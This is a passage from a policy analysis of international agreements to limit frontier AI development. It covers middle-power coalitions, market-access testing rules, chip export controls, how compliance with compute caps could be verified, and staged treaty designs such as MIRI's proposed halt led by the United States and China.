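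The critic also objected that the United States would not retaliate against the whole group, and could instead approach members one at a time and make leaving attractive. The author called this a good point that he hadn't had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He said the agreement ultimately needs governments that deeply believe in the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence would end their state's independence even in the best case would be hard to tempt, but members with shallower motives could be easy to win over.

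The critic's argument is stronger. Suppose ten members each lose 1% of their income to American tariffs, and the United States offers an exemption to any that leaves. The first to leave recovers the 1% and still benefits from the pressure that the other nine apply. This is Barrett's free-rider problem, with the United States also rewarding the free rider. Heavy exit penalties would help only if the remaining members imposed them on a former partner, and would also make governments more reluctant to join. Another participant in the discussion suggested that countries worried mainly about their sovereignty might find weapons of mass destruction a cheaper safeguard than a coalition.

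### A European deterrence coalition

A separate proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would begin with France, Britain, the EU or any other willing countries. Membership is open from the start, so the coalition doesn't have to wait until it represents a fifth of the world. The coalition would aim to create an international organisation that holds most frontier compute in a few secure sites and develops AI there. Each member would keep its own means of halting dangerous work, from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, unilateral intervention.

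The middle-power agreement publishes fixed limits for outsiders and a penalty for exceeding each one, whereas the European coalition would announce thresholds that are ambiguous but justifiable. The European proposal's author hopes these warnings will persuade analysts and voters in the resisting countries that a race is self-defeating, partly because it creates a danger of nuclear war. Ambiguity lets a government avoid carrying out a threat it has come to regret, but it also makes miscalculation more likely, because an American president might not know which training run would provoke France.

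The European coalition could start sooner than the middle-power agreement, but it would be weaker at first. Three or four governments could form it in a year, though it would have little economic power beyond the EU's own, and the military threat would come mostly from France and Britain. The middle-power agreement may never begin, but it would have more leverage if it did.

### Making tests the price of market access

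Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a milder use of the same leverage in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they think voluntary promises from companies are not enough and want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to combine their markets. A company could sell its models there only if it accepted independent audits and mandatory testing before release. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and would agree on red lines for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

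The EU AI Act is a fairly encouraging precedent. It already imposes obligations on developers that sell in Europe, and most leading developers signed its code of practice instead of leaving. If India and Japan made the same demands, a developer would lose more sales by refusing, but its testing costs would stay about the same because it could reuse most of the results.

Market access gives countries much less control over models that a company doesn't sell. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own research or supply it only to the US military, and offer other countries a weaker one. The more valuable AI becomes in research and war, the larger this gap in control will be.

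A further problem arises if the US government doesn't want its companies to sell. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. TASS's *Anthropic cuts off access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all its customers to comply. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic understood officials were worried about a way to bypass a safeguard on finding software flaws, but said they had given no details in writing.

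A threat to close foreign markets can influence Anthropic, which objected to the order, but is unlikely to sway a government that has just closed those markets itself. The episode also shows how quickly a frontier state can restrain a developer when it wants to. The order arrived on a Friday evening, and Anthropic complied even though it thought the government's reason was inadequate.

Testing also requires access to the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded government body of its kind. The institute usually tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American officials had reviewed them. An official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of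 OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. According to a letter from the institute's director, described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from every organisation outside the United States, though the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

If a coalition made testing a condition of sale, the United States could forbid its companies to submit to foreign tests. Each side would then be blocking trade that companies on both sides wanted. The coalition could give in first, because its hospitals, banks and armies would lack the best models while their American counterparts used them.

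### Bargaining for a share

In October, Britain regained access to AI models for pre-release testing without making threats. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles helped bring it about, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute then began testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan warned in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

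Some analysts think such bargains are the best that middle powers can do. An essay from Forethought, a research group, predicts that American companies will build superintelligence. It recommends that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, rather than form a coalition against the superpowers. They could host data centres, buy shares in the developers, use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy.

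The bargain needs a credible alternative, which is the difficult part by the essay's own account. The essay proposes that if the United States refused access and China offered it, the allies should be ready to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead. Much later, they might demand kill switches on American data centres so that they could respond if the United States broke the deal.

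If this leverage runs out, the essay proposes that middle powers first demand a pause, which it says the United States may refuse, and then demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack or dominate other countries. The essay acknowledges that this would be very hard to verify, and that a truly binding version would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI.

The June order supports the essay's claim that access is insecure, and Britain's experience suggests that a friendly government can sometimes recover it. But the strategy does little to bring about a cap and may work against one. Allies would speed up American development, and their threat to supply China would work only if they were willing to speed up Chinese development too. The essay notes that strong middle powers could press for a slowdown, but a country that has just bought billions of dollars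 of shares in AI developers would have less reason to do so. Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes a related argument, urging safety advocates in middle powers to turn from global governance to national interests.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a course between bargaining alone and confronting the superpowers. It argues that no middle power can match the United States or China by itself, but that middle powers together can build enough capacity to keep a real choice between suppliers. They would do this partly by making sure they can move their data and software between suppliers, and by concentrating on areas where they have strengths, such as industrial AI. Such a group would not be trying to limit anyone, but it might still be a useful first step towards a limit, because countries that can switch suppliers are harder to pressure one at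 a time.

### Would a joint developer help?

Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint developer whose members would share the expensive first stage of training, partly to give them more weight in negotiations. Narayan made a similar case for Britain, saying that the country needs to develop more technology itself to have a greater say, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Forethought's essay advises against this approach, arguing that the United States is too far ahead.

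Scale is a problem. A partnership that wanted half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have to spend about $25 billion, at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, before paying for buildings and power. OpenAI would have added more chips in the meantime. The EU and Japan could afford the $25 billion, but American companies design the chips and the US government can refuse to export them.

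A joint developer a year behind the frontier could make another June order much less painful, so its members would have less to fear from asking for stricter rules. It would also give them something to offer, since a promise to stop training means more from a country that is training. The developer would be most useful in negotiations when it was close to the frontier, but that is also when its members would have the most to lose from a cap. Barnett argues that restraint could plausibly be built around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies, and that this becomes harder as development spreads to more countries.

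Forethought's international project avoids some of this by including the United States. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the four supply-chain countries, and they would ban all frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. Middle powers would exchange their leverage for a partial veto, which is probably more than they could get through an embargo. But the project would build advanced AI rather than stop it, and China would not be a member.

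### When a training run moves abroad

Any group that limits training at home also has to deal with leakage. Suppose several European countries ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer there had planned one of 10^26. With 32,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take 90 days and use 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, the computing would cost about $140 million.

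The developer rents the same number of chips in a country without a cap and pays 20% more for them, bringing the cost to about $170 million. It doesn't have to ship any hardware. If the training data fill 60 terabytes, sending them over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 13 hours, and sending the finished model back takes less. The cap has added about $30 million to the developer's costs and delayed it by perhaps a few weeks. The European countries have lost a data-centre customer, and the developer still trains the same model.

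Countries without frontier developers could ban sales of a model in their markets, wherever it was trained. If a developer expects $1 billion in worldwide sales, 30% of them in these countries, it would still earn $700 million elsewhere, far more than the computing cost. The ban makes the training run unprofitable only if the group accounts for more than about 83% of sales. The threat of a ban is much better at enforcing safety tests. If the tests cost $10 million, the developer would rather pay for them than lose any market worth more than 1% of its sales. A fairly small group of countries can therefore use market rules to spread testing, but can't stop a run from moving unless the group accounts for a large majority of sales.

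Chip controls can make it harder for companies to move training to another country, and the United States introduced such controls on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been training models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Under the new rule, suppliers need an American licence to provide chips for any data centre, anywhere, that offers more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files regular reports.

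The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete the training run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer could try to combine more than 40 unlinked data centres, each just below the limit, but training one model across them would be slow and difficult. A developer could also hide its ownership, so the rule requires suppliers to investigate their customers. An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, similarly required buyers in China to screen remote users as a condition of certain chip sales.

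Companies do get around controls of this kind. Business Standard reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that several Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. However, the November rule is meant to cover chips already installed abroad, as data centres that don't get a licence risk losing future supplies.

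The United States can make such rules because other countries want its chips. It said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might restrict those countries' exports to America. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such disclosures could be useful to a later accord, even though Washington aimed to hold back China, not frontier AI.

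A coalition could adapt the method by restricting supply based on the size of training runs instead of the customer's nationality. South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, might supply memory and machines only to chipmakers whose customers report every run above 10^26 FLOP, wherever it takes place. This would burden the United States much less than an embargo, so American retaliation would be less likely. To turn the reporting requirement into a cap on the size of runs, the same countries would have to be ready to stop supplying the American companies that buy most of the chips.

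## Could a regional body verify limits on AI development?

A regional body could use existing methods to check incident reports and a register of chips in its members' territory. With a few years of work on new methods, it could probably check a cap on training there too. It could not confirm that developers in the United States or China were keeping to a cap unless those countries let its inspectors in.

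The amount of verification needed depends on what an agreement asks for.

| Stage | What inspectors must know | Who holds the information | What a regional inspectorate could see without a frontier state's help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | What a model did and what harm followed | Developers, and sometimes victims | Incidents that affect its own region |
| Register of chips and data centres | How many AI chips exist, where they are and who owns them | Chipmakers, their suppliers and data-centre owners | Declared sites at home, and large sites abroad from satellite pictures |
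| Cap on training | What the chips computed | Developers and cloud companies | Work done on chips at home |
| Limits on research | Which experiments people and AI systems run | Researchers and their employers | Work at home, published papers and tips from insiders |

Incident reporting is the least intrusive stage. A developer can describe what went wrong and what it changed afterwards without handing over its code or model weights. Incidents that nobody reports are hard to detect. If an AI system breaks into a bank in Singapore, the bank can report it and officials can compare its account with the developer's, but they have no such check on an incident that stays inside a laboratory in California. The incident-reporting pilot that Singapore has suggested would still need no new technology.

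### Counting chips and finding data centres

A register requires physical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, describes a low-tech version. Countries declare their AI data centres, inspectors visit and compare a random sample of chips with the register, and cameras confirm that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart rate both the register and the inspectors' checks as highly feasible within a year. Chips that report their own location would need better security first, which would take at least two years.

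*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspecting by video could save some of that labour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which is about enforcing American export controls, describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established.

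The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. If a team of four could inspect 20 sites a year, inspecting every site annually would take roughly 70 to 270 inspectors. The 2023 estimate is probably too low, but many of these sites contain few AI chips, and a regional body would cover only a fraction of them.

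Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors under an accord that included Taiwan could therefore record most new chips as they left the factory, even if the United States stayed out. They would know how many chips existed and which companies had ordered them, but not where the chips went next. TSMC's American customers would probably object to sharing this information, and the US government might forbid it.

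The existing stock of chips is harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each of those matched an H100, they would be enough for about 30 clusters of 32,000 chips, each able to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A register missing that many chips could support a reporting duty, but not a strict cap.

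Satellite images can help a regional body verify limits without the host country's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A regional body could therefore watch the largest American and Chinese sites being built and estimate their size, much as Epoch AI already does, but it could not tell from the images what the chips inside were doing.

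Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared facilities to be the first part of verification to fail as compute thresholds drop. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, and a regional inspectorate would similarly depend on what its members' agencies chose to share.

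### Checking what the chips computed

A cap on training requires evidence of how developers used their chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do any other large job?
4. Are there large collections of chips that nobody declared?

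A verification system is about as reliable as its weakest answer to the four questions. The report, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be used to answer all four questions, so the system could still work if one failed. Governments could start using the non-technical layers at short notice, but the technical ones need substantial research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state.

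Inspectors can check declared training by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of its model during training, and inspectors rerun short segments in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared training probably took place. This doesn't rule out other work on the same chips, so inspectors would also estimate how much computing the chips did in total, for example from their power use, and compare this with the declared amount.

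The stricter the cap, the more accurate that comparison has to be. Suppose inspectors are checking a data centre with 32,000 H100s, which would need 90 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26, they could rule out a violation at that site in those 90 days by accounting for a small part of the computing time. Under a cap of 10^25, they would have to account for more than 90% of it, and under the 10^24 cap in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, more than 99%.

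Measurements from outside the chips are probably too imprecise to verify a compute cap exactly. Ordinary training often repeats calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a declared run of 10^25 FLOP actually takes 1.5 × 10^25. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but a cap has to keep falling as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely, and see its main purpose as overseeing the newest capabilities while societies prepare defences.

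The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. The lead times assume serious political support.

| Method | What it can establish | Feasibility | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register and chip counts | Declared chips are where their owners say | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring entrances and exits | Chips don't leave a site unnoticed | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | The groups can't easily join one large training run | High | Under 1 year |
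| Power and network patterns | Chips are still doing work that inspectors have approved | High | Under 2 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | The declared work took place | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring devices attached to chips | What the chips are computing | Medium | 2–5 years |

Limits on the connections between chips look especially useful for an early cap. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer users' questions on its own. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only slow links between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. The limits might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and better methods for training across slow links could make the limits ineffective.

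Inspectors who monitor power patterns need to see the code only briefly. They measure the chips' activity while confirming that the work is permitted, then watch for changes in the readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. These records would provide evidence about declared sites, but the paper does not cover how to find undeclared ones.

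Cost estimates are rough, and most of the cost is hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times as many frontier AI chips. Attaching monitoring devices to existing chips should be cheaper, but precise checks might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Known funding has been far smaller. The Baker report lists $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the leading family of such devices, and another $2–10 million expected the following year for related work.

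### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects are harder to keep secret because they involve more people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Whistleblowing is the verification method that a regional body could most easily extend beyond its borders. The body could open a confidential channel to anyone, pay rewards and offer asylum. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family too. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Britain could also protect whistleblowers at Google DeepMind in London under its own law.

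Relying on employees to report violations has limits. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to meet employees regularly and in person, which requires the employer or its government to cooperate. An employee in China would take a far greater risk by reporting than one in London. A tip also usually needs confirmation, and a regional body that received one about a site in Texas would have no right to visit. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

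### Why research is harder to check than training

Some proposals would also restrict research into better algorithms, much of which takes very little compute. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations. Eight H100s fit in one server. The same innovations took about 10^21 FLOP or less, roughly 1/500,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

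No known method could find every small research cluster. But researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, and that makes their work easier to notice. Inspectors at large data centres could also review training code for unfamiliar methods. These reviews would keep new ideas out of the largest monitored training runs even if nobody had detected the original research.

Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising for detecting covert projects. For known developers, he favours automated reviews of a company's code that report only suspected violations. Permanent auditors are another option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any facility in a member country, with no right of refusal,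 though no member has ever requested one.

Monitors would have to watch fairly few people, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need chips but few if any experts. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

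A regional body would have a weak case for monitoring research so intrusively. If its members had no frontier developers, it would be monitoring their universities while the most important research continued elsewhere.

### Can early practice help a wider agreement?

Supporters of early regional inspections hope these would train inspectors, build trust and settle procedures that a wider agreement could adopt. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) offers the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. The two countries had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974, but it came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on how to verify compliance.

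The precedent supports the claims about training and procedures better than the claim about trust. The United States and the Soviet Union tested methods on each other, as Argentina and Brazil later did through ABACC. If Dutch inspectors visited data centres in Finland, they would learn a lot about inspecting them, but the visits would give China no reason to trust the United States.

The practical lessons could still save years. A European pilot might begin with JUPITER, a publicly owned supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Inspectors could find out how long it takes to count the chips, whether repeated calculations match closely enough, and how often honest users trigger an alarm. Several of Scher and Thiergart's methods have lead times of up to five years, and they recommend starting early on the slowest. If a serious accident made the United States and China willing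 to accept a cap, they could use tested methods instead of waiting for the research.

Britain's AI Security Institute has already run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test models confidentially, using security features in the chips, according to Baker and colleagues. These features are supposed to allow testing without the evaluator seeing the model's weights or the developer seeing the test questions. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this to work between rival states.

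Outsiders would also learn little from a regional pilot about how well the methods work against a government that wants to cheat. To test that, Baker and colleagues recommend having top security experts try to break the systems before anyone relies on them.

### Facilities abroad and secrets inside them

The main objection to a regional inspectorate is that most of the facilities that matter lie outside its territory. Even perfect inspections in every country except the United States and China would miss more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

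The planned campus in Abu Dhabi could be a partial exception. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, and if American developers use the site, inspectors could practise inspecting frontier AI development there. But the United States could make chip sales conditional on keeping foreign inspectors out.

Developers also have good reasons to refuse inspection. An inspector who sees enough to confirm what a model computed may also learn how to copy it, and some of the work may be military. Baker and colleagues propose reducing these risks by having inspectors analyse sensitive data on isolated computers that can report only a short result, such as pass or fail. The chips and devices needed to do this securely between rivals don't exist yet.

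*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have access to the buildings and could read internal messages, code and records of chip use. On the risk to trade secrets, the commentary argues that states can already steal them through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs.

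That answer is only partly convincing, because stealing secrets takes time and may fail, whereas an inspector with permission to read everything could take them all at once. The proposal is more persuasive as a trade in which each government gives up some secrecy to see what its rival is doing. But a regional inspectorate has no frontier laboratory of its own to open in return.

A regional body could still supply inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that countries may trust a third party more readily than a rival to act in good faith, although a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence resources. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. If the United States and China agreed to be inspected, experienced inspectors from Finland or Singapore would be natural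 candidates.

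## How would the proposed staged agreements move from one step to the next?

Researchers who have designed staged agreements describe most of the stages clearly but have written much less about what would make governments move from one to the next. Clauses from other treaties could make some of these moves quicker or even automatic. For a cap on training, though, each clause would still let the United States block the change or leave the agreement.

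Four proposals cover most of the range of designs. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in which the United States and China lead a halt to frontier development. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, backed by an agreement on who may buy advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty that lets developers go ahead unless an audit finds too much risk. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, starts with national laws.

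| Design | Who starts | Early steps | End point | What leads to the next step | Could one region start it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt led by the United States and China | Those two countries | Joint declaration, secure channels, notice of large training runs | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | Political will | Only the groundwork |
| AI agency and chip agreement | The United States and its allies, probably without China | Shared model tests, chip registry | Inspected national rules, with no cap | Pressure for common rules, then control of chip exports | The tests, but not the chip agreement |
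| Conditional AI safety treaty | Countries with AI safety institutes | Audits of models above a threshold | Power to pause development | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | Yes, for models sold there |
| *A Narrow Path* | Individual countries | National bans and licences | International limits, then controlled development | National laws in enough countries | Yes, but it would cover few frontier developers |

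### A halt led by the United States and China

The treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the four. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to show inspectors its code and training data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. People may keep using existing models but may not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

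The upper limit is about 1/500 of the compute estimated for Grok 4. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows in advance how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members had, which forced them to scrap dozens of large warships.

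Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Those chips, running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored cluster at the limit could therefore easily evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban.

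This margin would not last. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after two years the same 16 chips could match that two-year training run in less than three months. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

An Executive Council runs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either country can block an amendment or a short-notice inspection. A technical body can propose new thresholds, which either country can veto. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

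Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against governments that want to relax the limits, but that protection is incomplete. If the research restrictions failed to stop algorithms from improving, either country could weaken the agreement by refusing to lower the thresholds.

### From a declaration to a ban

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to this agreement and beyond it:

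1. The United States and China jointly declare limits on their use of AI, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track chips and research at home.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Other countries start to disclose information voluntarily.
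3. They negotiate the ban and test ways to verify it.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

The staged agreements are presented as a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", and nothing in them obliges either country to continue. The hardest move is from warnings to the ban. At first, if a company planned a run as large as Grok 4's, its government would only have to notify the other side. Two stages later, the company would have to make the run 500 times smaller. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, suggests that an alarming crisis or near miss, public pressure, or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers could lead governments to act. None of these is part of the design, so the early stages would mainly help governments act faster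 once they had decided to.

Speed would then matter a great deal. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, authorities start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register all covered clusters, although the plan allows two years to find the smallest. The plan also assumes that governments have been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty begins. Countries without frontier developers could track the clusters on their own territory without waiting for the United States or China.

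### Drawing in the countries that stay out

A halt that covered only the United States and China would eventually fail, because developers elsewhere would catch up. MIRI therefore proposes letting new members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications. Richer countries would give poorer ones technical help and pay a share of their costs. Small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, but the founders would already have paid for much of the early work.

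Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. This is partly to protect companies inside the agreement from competitors that save money on safety. If a country still held out, members could turn to trade sanctions and visa bans. MIRI expects the pressure to grow because chips wear out and become obsolete. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

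The treaty also lets members sabotage or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware of any state trying to build superintelligence, including states that have not joined. Either action would be most dangerous if the target had nuclear weapons.

How well these offers and penalties work depends heavily on who makes them. Few countries could do without trade with both the United States and China, so a coalition led by those two could probably bring in almost every other country. A group of middle powers has much less compute to share and would be pressuring economies larger than its own, as with the penalty agreement some of them might form.

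### Chips as the reward for joining

Belfield starts with institutions that already exist. National AI safety institutes would test new models, work together through their network, and agree on common safeguards at the AI summits. An International AI Agency would then check whether companies and countries kept to these safeguards, at first through published documents and remote monitoring, and later by auditing data centres.

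A Secure Chips Agreement would develop alongside the agency. Its members would first register each advanced chip under a unique ID, then audit the companies that handle the chips, and later require security features in the chips. Finally, they would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not approved. A country could not get around this for long by stockpiling chips, because they would soon be out of date.

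Belfield expects each step to create pressure for the next. Countries with strict rules don't want others to undercut them, and companies would rather face one set of tests than a dozen. Events since he wrote in 2024 have only partly supported this. The institutes tested new models and formed a network, but the summits then did not produce the shared thresholds that would have been the next step.

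His nuclear precedent was also slow. The IAEA began work in 1957, the NPT tied nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards about a decade later, and the agency's standard inspection agreement came 13 years after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have a standard inspection agreement until 2040.

The reward is a strong incentive for countries that import chips, but the United States designs most of them. The registry would need reports from at least six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), and all but TSMC are American. A region could therefore start the shared tests without American consent, but not the chip agreement. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and American fears of espionage. He also expects complaints that the agreement unfairly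 divides the world into countries that are allowed the technology and countries that are not.

The earlier steps could also make a cap on training harder to achieve. The agency would promote frontier AI as well as police it, and members would earn the right to accumulate more chips, so their developers would have more to lose if governments later tried to limit training.

A related design by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would certify whole countries against common AI standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This design might suit a region with a large market better, since the region could impose the trade rule without controlling any part of the chip supply chain.

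### Letting an audit decide

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that includes audits of developers' models, security and risk management. If an audit finds problems, the treaty already allows AI safety institutes to take stricter action without waiting for governments to negotiate another treaty.

Current tests cannot show that a model is safe. Small changes in how testers word a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model could cause harm. The treaty's strictness would therefore depend on who had to prove what. Luca Righetti recommends tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe, so unclear evidence would stop development under their approach but not under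 Righetti's.

The choice of auditor matters as much. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute would then decide whether most frontier models could go ahead. Scholefield and colleagues also mention regional institutes as a way to help countries with less expertise. These institutes could still test models sold in their region and withhold approval there.

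Some researchers would rather begin with a framework convention, as climate negotiators did. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating each one. This would make it harder for governments to stop after the first agreement, though they could still reject the protocols that were negotiated.

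### Starting with national laws

*A Narrow Path* proposes that countries pass national laws before they have a treaty. These first-phase laws, which include bans on some dangerous kinds of AI and licences for large training runs, are meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second phase, countries create international institutions so that rivalry between countries does not undo these laws. In the third, they develop advanced AI under human control.

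In 2025, ControlAI and the research group Apart Research invited outside teams to look for weaknesses in the first phase. One weakness is that when countries pass laws one at a time, a developer can move a training run to wherever the law is loosest. Any country could go first, but the first phase would do little to restrain frontier development until the United States and China had passed similar laws.

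### Clauses that let an agreement tighten

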